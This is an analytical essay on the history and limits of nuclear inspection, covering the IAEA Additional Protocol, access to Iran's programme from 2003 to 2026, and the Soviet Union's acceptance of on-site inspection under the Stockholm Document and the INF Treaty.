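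But the claim goes too far if "matter" means the ability to build a bomb. Japan, Germany and South Korea could each build one fairly quickly, and all three accepted the Protocol. South Korea disclosed past enrichment experiments in 2004 as it prepared its first declaration under the Protocol, so wider reporting revealed work that ordinary inspections had missed. Governments' intentions also change. A country that accepts the Protocol while it has nothing to hide will find it harder to start a secret programme later, although it may stop cooperating, as Iran did in 2021.

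Supporters of the Protocol have another reply. If nearly everyone accepts it, refusal itself becomes evidence, and a refuser pays for the suspicion. How strong that evidence is depends on how many honest states also refuse:

Chance that a refuser has a secret programme = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × h)

Here p is the share of all states with secret programmes, s is the share of those states that refuse, and h is the share of honest states that refuse. Suppose that p is 2% and s is 90%. If half of honest states refuse, the chance that a refusing state has a secret programme is about 3.5%. If 24% of honest states refuse, roughly the share of states with comprehensive agreements that now lack a Protocol, the chance is about 7%. It reaches 48% only if the share of honest states that refuse falls to 2%.

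A state's refusal to accept wider safeguards is currently only weak evidence that it is hiding something. The refusals of Brazil, Argentina and Egypt make it weaker, because a government with something to hide can repeat their arguments. Inspectors learn more when they combine a refusal with other evidence, such as the bombed building in Syria.

Refusing also seems to have had only modest consequences so far. Exporters restrict enrichment and reprocessing technology, but their 2011 rule left open the possibility of sales to Argentina and Brazil, and the United States signed its 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia without requiring the Protocol. Refusal does not seem to hurt a country's standing at the IAEA either. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has been the agency's Director General since 2019.

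A state that refuses the Protocol also forgoes the broader conclusion and the lighter routine inspections that can come with it. For states that have the conclusion, analysts now group the possible routes to bomb material by how long they would take (up to two years, two to five years, or longer) and direct more checks at the short ones. By mid-2025 the Agency had applied this method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. It now plans to adapt the method for states without the Protocol. This might bring some of them more visits, but only to places inspectors can already visit under existing agreements.

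Governments that want recognition for accepting wider safeguards can get it. Rasheed, in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reported in November 2026 that the United Arab Emirates had secured the Agency's highest assurance for a fourth year, which the country presents as an achievement. Syria's new government may want similar recognition. It promised inspectors access to the bombed site in June 2025, and the European Union has since urged it to adopt a Protocol "to rebuild confidence". But the EU had already fully restored its cooperation agreement with Syria by then, evidently without making the Protocol a condition.

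## Iran: inspection rights gained and lost, 2003–2026

Iran has accepted wider inspections twice and ended them twice. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in May 1974 and remains in force, so the IAEA has never lost its basic legal right to inspect Iran's nuclear material. What inspectors could actually see has changed a good deal:

| Period | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|
| December 2003 – February 2006 | Declared nuclear facilities, and other places under the Additional Protocol |
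| February 2006 – January 2016 | Mainly declared nuclear facilities |
| January 2016 – February 2021 | Declared facilities, other places under the Protocol, centrifuge workshops and uranium mills |
| February 2021 – June 2025 | Declared nuclear facilities, including the enrichment plants |
| June 2025 – February 2026 | Nothing at first, then many of the undamaged facilities but no bombed ones |
| Since 28 February 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power station |

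### Voluntary inspections, 2003–2006

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors then learned that Iran had hidden nuclear experiments from them for nearly two decades. In October 2003, with American troops in neighboring Iraq, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol.

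Iran signed its Protocol on 18 December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol voluntarily until February 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board. That month the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol in response. Because the Protocol had never entered into force, Iran could do this without withdrawing from it. The Council ordered Iran to halt enrichment and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused.

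Inspectors kept visiting declared plants, but in 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was secretly building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. In 2007 Iran had abandoned the 1992 rule on reporting new plants early and gone back to the old 180-day deadline. The Protocol alone might not have exposed Fordow, but without it inspectors had little chance of finding the plant before foreign intelligence services did.

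### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It took effect in January 2016. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, including an enrichment ceiling of 3.67%, and the other parties lifted many sanctions. Inspectors gained more access than in any other country at the time:

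- Iran applied the Additional Protocol again and resumed early reporting of new plants.
- Inspectors could visit Natanz every day, and instruments there measured the enrichment level continuously.
- For 20 years, the IAEA would monitor the manufacture of centrifuge rotors and bellows, the parts that are hardest to make.
- For 25 years, it would track uranium concentrate from the mills onwards.

The last two measures made a secret enrichment plant much harder to supply, because Iran would have had to hide a uranium source and a centrifuge factory as well as the plant itself.

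The deal also set a deadline for resolving disputes over access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to comply. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the three European states and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics objected that 24 days gave Iran time to remove evidence. But uranium dust is hard to remove completely, and in 2019 inspectors found traces of it at a Tehran warehouse that Iran had already emptied. The deadline was probably adequate for detecting work with nuclear material, but less so for detecting computer modelling or tests of ordinary explosives, which may leave no such traces.

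### The US exit and Iran's halt

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to its main nuclear limits. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to end the extra inspections unless the sanctions were eased.

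Iran stopped applying the Protocol, the early-reporting rule and the deal's monitoring measures on 23 February 2021. The IAEA could no longer visit undeclared places or the workshops that made, assembled and tested centrifuges. The agency disputes Iran's right to drop the early-reporting rule, which it regards as part of the 1974 safeguards agreement.

For a while Iran let some cameras keep running but withheld the recordings. In September 2021 it agreed to extend this monitoring, and Western governments dropped a planned Board resolution against it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. When the Board did criticise Iran in June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras. Iran had learned it could trade access for milder treatment by the Board. It also barred several enrichment experts from the inspection team, using its right to reject individual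 inspectors.

Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants. Natanz and Fordow were under regular inspection when Director General Rafael Grossi visited them in November 2024, according to the IAEA (2024). They could therefore measure the uranium that Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, but inspectors had no power to stop the enrichment.

### From the finding of 12 June 2025 to a new war

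On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over several undeclared places where inspectors had found uranium traces amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Since 2019 Iran had failed to give "technically credible answers" about the traces, in the IAEA's words as reported by Newsday. Inspectors had obtained some of the evidence through the access that Iran withdrew in 2021.

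Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Board's documents show that it made the non-compliance finding before the strikes, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and presents it as a response to Iran's refusals after them.

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In Cairo on 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, though the text is secret. By November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the IAEA (2025). They had not visited any bombed facility, and Iran had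 not sent the report it owed on the material there.

Meanwhile UN sanctions returned through an unusual clause that accompanied the 2015 deal. If any remaining party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won 4 of 15 votes, as the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records, and the sanctions returned in late September.

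This widened enforcement authority, because negotiators had agreed on the penalty ten years in advance. But governments held the power to trigger it and did not need a finding from the inspectors. The penalty also did not restore access. On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

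The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped inspecting. By the time of its June report, it had returned only to Bushehr. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final deal, under which it might be diluted in Iran under IAEA supervision. A week later Grossi said that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal, as News Channel 5's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

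### The September 2026 referral

The Statute requires the Board to report a finding of non-compliance, but the Board let five meetings pass without reporting Iran. In an explanation published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the sponsors said the Board had wanted to give Iran time to change course. Support for acting grew slowly, from 19 votes for the November 2025 resolution to 21 for one in June 2026. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

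Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The legal objection is weak, because the Board had made a formal finding and the Statute requires a report. But the five postponements suggest that politics decided the timing.

The referral has had little visible effect so far. The sanctions were already back, the Council was already receiving Grossi's reports on Iran, and Russia and China can veto any new measures. Iran had much less access left to withdraw than in 2006, and it let inspectors into Bushehr within days of the vote.

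In its next report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA took a softer line on how to proceed. It encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, and suggested that "such incremental steps" could lead back to normal inspections, according to Arab News. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help, according to a Persian version of the report on the Iranian news site Tabnak. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany instead accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

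On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of threatened or bombed sites while it refused to condemn the attacks. By 1 December talks between Iran and the United States had been deadlocked for months, and Trump said Washington was no longer seeking a deal, according to Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*.

### The 440.9 kg that nobody can account for

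Before the strikes in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' past output and information Iran provided.

A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so at 60% enrichment the calculation is:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 264.5 kg of uranium-235

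264.5 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

That is where the figure of about ten weapons comes from. It assumes that all the uranium is at the full 60% and that further enrichment wastes none of it. In practice, enriching it to the 90% typical of weapons would leave some uranium-235 behind:

Uranium at 90% = 440.9 × (0.60 − w) ÷ (0.90 − w)

If the material left over from further enrichment is still at 20%, Iran would get about 252 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or nine significant quantities. If Iran ran the leftovers down to 5%, it would get about 285 kg, or just over ten.

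Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes little work because most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238 at low enrichment. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Starting from 60% uranium, with waste at 20%, it takes about 2.2 units. Iran would still need working centrifuges, and would have to turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon.

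Inspectors normally measure a container, seal it, and point a camera at the store. On later visits they check that nobody has opened or moved the container, instead of remeasuring everything. This unbroken record, called continuity of knowledge, lets them rely on an old measurement. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within a month. By December 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for almost 18 months.

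New access would not necessarily let inspectors account for all the uranium. If they returned and found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one bomb's worth. Iran might say that the bombing destroyed it. The uranium was stored as uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air when a container breaks, so inspectors would have to look for residues in collapsed halls and tunnels and estimate how much had escaped. They might never be able to rule out that someone had removed the missing uranium before they arrived.

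Even if inspectors found all 440.9 kg, they would still have other uranium and centrifuges to account for. Iran also had 184.1 kg of uranium enriched up to 20% and about 6,000 kg enriched up to 5%, and inspectors have lost track of both. They lost track of centrifuge production in February 2021, so they cannot say how many centrifuges Iran might have in places they have never seen. Shortly before the June 2025 war, Iran told them about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but they have never been inside and do not know exactly where it is.

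Satellite images and other intelligence provide only some of the missing information. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium, or nearly five significant quantities, remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In February 2026 the Agency saw vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored such material, but it could not tell what they were carrying. Israel reportedly believes that Iran moved some uranium and centrifuges to another underground site near Natanz. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* reports that researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, studied six years of images of that site and could neither confirm nor refute the claim about centrifuges.

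None of this shows that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. It means that the IAEA can no longer say that Iran hasn't.

### Two accounts of who is to blame

Iran traces the dispute to the American withdrawal in 2018 and blames the loss of inspections on the attacks. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says the bombing made safe access "materially impossible" and that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. Grossi told the Board on the first day of the June 2025 strikes that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. But the IAEA has not formally condemned the American and Israeli strikes, and Iran questions the agency's impartiality because of this.

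Western governments reply that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Farrey (2026) spoke for Britain, France, Germany and the United States in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*. She acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said the IAEA saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away from the damaged plants and could return at short notice. Britain, France and Germany also stress that they took no part in the strikes.

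Each side is right about some of the losses. Iran has a strong case that the United States broke the bargain behind the extra inspections of 2016–2021. Even so, that would not excuse Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces, because the 1974 agreement already required it to declare nuclear material. The attacks clearly caused the halt in inspections in June 2025, when the IAEA pulled its inspectors out. But physical danger explains Iran's continuing refusals less well. After the memorandum collapsed, inspectors asked to visit a research reactor and a laboratory complex in Tehran that the June 2025 strikes had not damaged, and Iran didn't let them in. It admitted them to Bushehr, although an attack in 2026 had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

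Iran's other argument fits these refusals better. According to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a Savage Minds commentary, Iran says inspectors could gather information that would help the United States and Israel choose targets, and it has accused Grossi of passing those countries sensitive information. Iran has not publicly proved that accusation. The fear has a precedent in Iraq, where American officials admitted in 1999 that the United States had used UN weapons inspections as cover for spying. Trump has also threatened further strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

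The risk depends on what the inspectors would reveal. Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for years, so an attacker hardly needed the IAEA to find them, though details of their layout might have helped. The current location of a few hundred kilograms of movable uranium would be far more useful to an attacker, and it is also what the IAEA most needs to know.

The Jewish Press's *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, argues that transparency is the best protection against attack. Natanz and Fordow were open to inspectors until the bombing began, so inspection alone did not protect them. The editorial replies that Iran's stockpile provoked the strikes. That may be true, but inspectors were measuring that stockpile until the attack.

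Iran could meet part of the objection by reporting how much uranium survived without saying where it is, but it has not offered to do so. Although the IAEA could not verify the figure without visiting the material, inspectors would at least have a declaration to test later.

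## How the Soviet Union came to accept foreign inspectors, 1986–1988

Soviet leaders long refused foreign inspectors, arguing that what inspectors learned might help an enemy choose targets. Iran gives the same reason today. From 1963 the Soviet Union supported IAEA inspections in other countries, but it kept foreign inspectors away from its own armed forces until 1986. Within two years, American inspectors were living beside a Soviet missile factory.

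### How many inspections a test ban needed

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958. Seismometers could pick up most underground explosions but couldn't always tell a small one from an earthquake. That summer, scientists from both sides had concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They didn't settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a doubtful tremor needed an on-site inspection (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

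The United States usually demanded 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet side first wanted a veto over each visit, then dropped that demand, and in late 1961 rejected visits altogether. At the end of 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three a year. President John F. Kennedy's government had lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

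The American figure implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. Suppose that five of the 100 were secret tests, that inspectors chose sites at random, and that they recognised any test site they visited. Their chance of catching at least one test would be:

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one of five tests |
|---|---|
| 20 | 68% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 3 | 14% |

Real inspectors would do better than this by picking the most suspicious tremors. But going from Khrushchev's three inspections to Kennedy's lowest figure of five added only about nine percentage points, so seismology is unlikely to be why the talks failed.

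Part of the trouble was that Khrushchev thought an American ambassador had said two to four inspections would do. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number the ambassador had mentioned was eight to ten. He also offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place.

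Khrushchev did not believe such assurances. On 15 July 1963 he told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that he would not allow a single inspection. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared them to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev answered that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

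Khrushchev's suspicion had some basis. President Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The Soviet Union rejected his 1955 proposal for mutual overflights, and in May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory. But Khrushchev also had something to hide. In July 1962 the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about concealing "his relative weakness", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev later gave the same reason in his memoirs.

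At the July 1963 meeting Khrushchev also offered to let Western inspectors staff control posts at railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads in agreed zones, to watch for troops massing for a surprise attack, if Soviet inspectors could do the same in the West. Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, and Khrushchev said no. He was willing, at least as a proposal, to let foreigners watch troop movements, but not to let them see anything that might reveal how few missiles he had. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors.

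### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

The Soviet stock of warheads became comparable with the American one around 1972, according to estimates in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). Moscow still held out against foreign inspection for more than another decade, so parity may have made inspection easier to accept but was not enough by itself.

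Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August. President Ronald Reagan refused to join the moratorium, citing doubts about verification. By spring 1986 Gorbachev was under pressure to resume testing, according to the National Security Archive. This gave him a political reason to show that foreigners could check a test ban on Soviet soil.

The opportunity came through a private project. In October 1985 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, proposed a nongovernmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. He said, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," but in practice he did. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov got government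 approval within days. On 9 July the Communist Party leadership adopted the *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), which formally backed the project and told the party's propaganda department to arrange an interview in *Pravda* and a television report.

On the same day, the two teams set up their first station. By the end of August they had three, each about 200 km from the test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan (Cochran, 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*). They later put instruments at the bottom of boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used. Higher frequencies can reveal an explosion that an earthquake would otherwise hide. In Norwegian recordings from 1979, the signal from a distant earthquake filled the trace at low frequencies, but a half-kiloton explosion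 in Kazakhstan stood out as a sharp spike at higher ones.

The scientists could not record Soviet tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before an explosion and sealed the instruments. In the first two months, the stations were out of action about half the time. Cochran argued that this mattered little because the aim was to show that seismologists could verify the absence of secret tests, and because the project now received advance notice of Soviet tests, which no foreigner had been given before. His argument is fair as far as the technology goes, but the scientists were working as guests of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, without a treaty, and the army could shut off their instruments.

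### Exercises and the Stockholm Document

The first binding commitment concerned conventional forces rather than nuclear weapons. In January 1984, 35 states, including the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania, opened a conference in Stockholm on reducing the risk of war in Europe. They argued over the conference's purpose for about eighteen months. NATO wanted detailed rules about military exercises, because an army can use an exercise to assemble for an attack. The Soviet Union preferred general pledges.

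In August 1986 the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, accepted on-site inspection. Negotiators bargained hard over the last three weeks, partly about aircraft. The Soviet Union had wanted inspectors to fly in the host country's planes with its crews, while NATO proposed planes from neutral countries. According to Swiss delegates quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks*, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze was prepared to accept neutral planes. Under the final text, the two states involved would choose the aircraft by agreement.

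The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) required states to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers from the other states if at least 17,000 troops took part. Each state also had to publish a calendar every November of its exercises for the next year, and it could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar had listed it.

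A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other had to agree. The other state had to reply within 24 hours of the request and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36. Once the inspectors reached the area they had named, they had 48 hours to search it from the ground, the air or both. The host could still keep them out of sensitive sites and defence installations.

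No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Khrushchev had also offered at most three for a test ban, but these inspectors would be looking for troop concentrations, which he had been willing to let foreigners watch. A state's allies could have used up the low quota with friendly visits. In an annex reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library (1986), the participants promised not to use alliances to get around the system.

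The rules took effect in January 1987. On 28 August American officers began the first inspection, of a Soviet exercise near Minsk. British officers inspected troops in East Germany the next month, and Soviet officers made inspections in NATO countries that autumn. Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, writes that the reports on 18 inspections suggest states meant to follow the rules, though there were rumours that some hosts or inspectors kept to the letter more than the spirit. The rules widened only access authority. Inspectors sent their reports to all 35 states, but no common body ruled on compliance and the document contained no penalties.

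The rules also excluded American territory. They covered Europe as far east as the Ural Mountains, so inspectors could visit American forces in West Germany but not bases in Texas.

### What the INF Treaty allowed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty brought inspectors to both superpowers' home territory. Gorbachev and Reagan signed it on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and missile sites, and updated it every six months. Five kinds of inspection checked these declarations:

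| Inspection | When | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July–August 1988 | Counted missiles and launchers at the listed sites |
| Elimination | July 1988 – May 1991 | Watched crews burn, blow up, crush or launch the missiles |
| Close-out | After a site had given up its missiles | Confirmed that nothing banned remained |
| Short-notice | 1988–2001 | Returned to current and former missile sites |
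| Portal monitoring | 1988–2001 | Lived beside one factory in each country and checked what came out |

Each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. That allowed each side at most 185 inspections in total. The declining quota made sense because after 1991 there should have been no banned missiles left to count.

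Under the Inspection Protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a team of up to ten making a short-notice visit gave 16 hours' notice that it was flying to an agreed airport. It did not name the site it would inspect until 4 to 24 hours after landing. The host then had to stop missiles from leaving the site and get the team there within nine hours. A government that had hidden a few missiles at a listed base would have had little time to move them.

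The Soviet Union could still have hidden missiles somewhere else, because inspectors had no right to visit a place that was not on the treaty's list. IAEA safeguards had the same weakness before the Additional Protocol. To monitor unlisted places, each country relied on national technical means, its own satellites and other intelligence. Both governments may have accepted this gap because the missiles, which were 16 metres long and travelled on huge trucks, were easier to spot than centrifuges.

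By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. They could keep the warheads, and nobody checked what happened to them. Von Hippel and colleagues recall a Reagan administration official explaining at the ratification hearings that verifying the warheads' destruction would have been too intrusive.

Many of the missiles were based in other countries, such as West Germany, Britain, Italy, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. These countries were not parties to the treaty, so inspectors also needed their consent, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains. The two superpowers obtained it through separate agreements with their allies.

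### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

Portal monitoring existed because the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, had a first stage that looked very similar to that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. A factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, assembled both missiles, and satellites could not show which one was inside a closed canister on a railway wagon.

Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived outside the Votkinsk plant from July 1988. They could stop and measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside. They later added an X-ray machine that could measure the missile's second stage through the canister wall. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed over how to use it, and the Soviet plant shipped missiles without a scan before they agreed on a procedure. Soviet inspectors lived in Magna,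 Utah, beside a factory that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

Radiation measurements were useful at SS-25 bases, some of which had previously held SS-20s, because the SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three. They were no use at Votkinsk, since missiles left there without warheads. The plutonium in a warhead, mainly the isotope plutonium-240, gives off neutrons, many of which pass through a missile's canister. Inspectors could place a neutron detector at agreed points outside the canister and compare the readings with those from a known missile.

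A rough calculation shows how the pattern differs. Ignoring absorption and scattering, the neutron count from each warhead falls with the square of its distance from the detector:

Count ∝ 1/d₁² + 1/d₂² + 1/d₃²

Suppose that three identical warheads are evenly spaced around the centre line of a canister, each half a metre from it, and that a detector is one metre from the centre line. When the detector faces a warhead, it is 0.5 m from that warhead and 1.32 m from the other two, and the count is about 5.1 in arbitrary units. When it faces the gap between two warheads, it is 0.87 m from each of them and 1.5 m from the third, and the count is about 3.1. The count is therefore about 65% higher facing a warhead than facing a gap. A single warhead on the centre line would give the same count from every side.

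Counting neutrons this way shows how the warheads are arranged but fairly little about how they are built. Each side could therefore learn what it needed without seeing the other's warhead design. The strategic points in IAEA safeguards are a similar compromise.

### American second thoughts

For decades Soviet officials had refused American demands for inspection. American officials could demand extensive inspections at little risk because they expected a refusal. When Soviet officials began to accept, American agencies had to consider what Soviet inspectors would see at American sites.

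Seismologists were the first to run into American restrictions on Soviet access. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet scientists to choose sites for seismic stations around the Nevada test site. The Reagan administration would not let them visit those sites unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method of measuring an explosion's size with a cable buried close to it. The Soviet government refused, so the scientists spent their seven days in the country without seeing the sites, and chose them in California using slides, maps and rock samples. The NRDC's Cochran complained that Americans were freer to do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists were in the United States. He was a party to the dispute, but the restrictions are documented, and Soviet seismologists did not get to work in Nevada until 1988.

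The Reagan administration said that it could not ratify a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons until verification improved. *The Politics of Verification* argues that prompt ratification would have turned attention to stricter limits, which the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to avoid. On that account, verification was partly an excuse, and Soviet concessions could weaken it. In 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed that each would measure one explosion at the other's test site (The Moscow Times, 2018), and they did so in 1988.

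In the INF talks, the United States had proposed short-notice inspections of any suspicious site. In the summer of 1987, Soviet negotiators accepted the idea, but said it must also apply to American bases and private factories. American intelligence agencies, the armed forces and weapons manufacturers objected, and in August the United States dropped the proposal. It argued that a total ban needed less checking than a limit, because a single missile would prove a breach. But someone would still have to find the missile, and a ban did nothing to help find one in an unlisted warehouse. The finished treaty gave inspectors no right to search unlisted sites, largely because the United States had chosen to drop its proposal.

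The United States also refused to discuss limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, arguing that nobody could tell them from conventional ones without intrusive checks. The Soviet Union was by then willing to invite foreigners aboard a warship, and in July 1989 Velikhov arranged a demonstration on the cruiser *Slava*, where a helicopter carrying a neutron detector picked up a nuclear warhead from as far as 70 metres away.

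### Did Stockholm lead to INF?

The Soviet Union accepted foreign monitoring in what looks like a series of steps, admitting private seismologists first, then inspectors of military exercises, then inspectors of missiles. In August 1986, a Western diplomat quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* said the concession at Stockholm could have "heavy implications" for other talks. If the trust built at each step led to the next, this would be the best historical support for widening a verifier's authority in stages.

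The good behavior of Stockholm inspectors cannot explain why Moscow accepted INF inspectors, because Moscow agreed to them before the first Stockholm inspection. Gorbachev offered on-site inspection in January 1986, in his plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. He accepted intrusive verification of an INF agreement in principle at the Reykjavik summit that October, according to the negotiating history in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). By July 1987 the Soviet side had agreed in principle to exchange data, let inspectors watch the destruction of missiles, and accept on-site inspection. The first Stockholm inspection took place a month later.

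The same few people made both decisions. Hotta (2021) attributes the Stockholm concession to Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky working together, and Gorbachev and Shevardnadze also directed policy on INF. In both negotiations they had to overcome a military establishment used to secrecy. *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), a declassified CIA assessment, dates the tightening of party control over the armed forces from Gorbachev's first hours in office, when he excluded senior officers from his predecessor's funeral. He also kept his defence minister at a lower rank in the Politburo, the party's top body, than the two previous ministers had held. The CIA thought control tightened further after May 1987, when a small foreign aircraft landed on Red Square, but by then Gorbachev had twice accepted foreign inspection in principle.

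Both agreements therefore most likely followed from the same political change. Stockholm may still have helped by setting a precedent. Once the Soviet government had signed a document that let foreign officers inspect its troops and gave it no right to refuse, its generals could no longer argue that such inspections were unthinkable. Signing was enough to set the precedent, whether or not any inspections had taken place.

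Experience did matter when the two countries negotiated the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which they signed in July 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The negotiators could build on three years of INF inspections, including arguments like the one over the X-ray machine. START has its own long protocol on inspections and continuous monitoring. It also let inspectors look at the front end of a deployed missile to check how many warheads it carried.

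### From START to 2026

INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty specified. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START, which entered into force in December 1994, until it expired in December 2009, more than 21 years after the first monitors arrived. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year but no permanent presence at factories.

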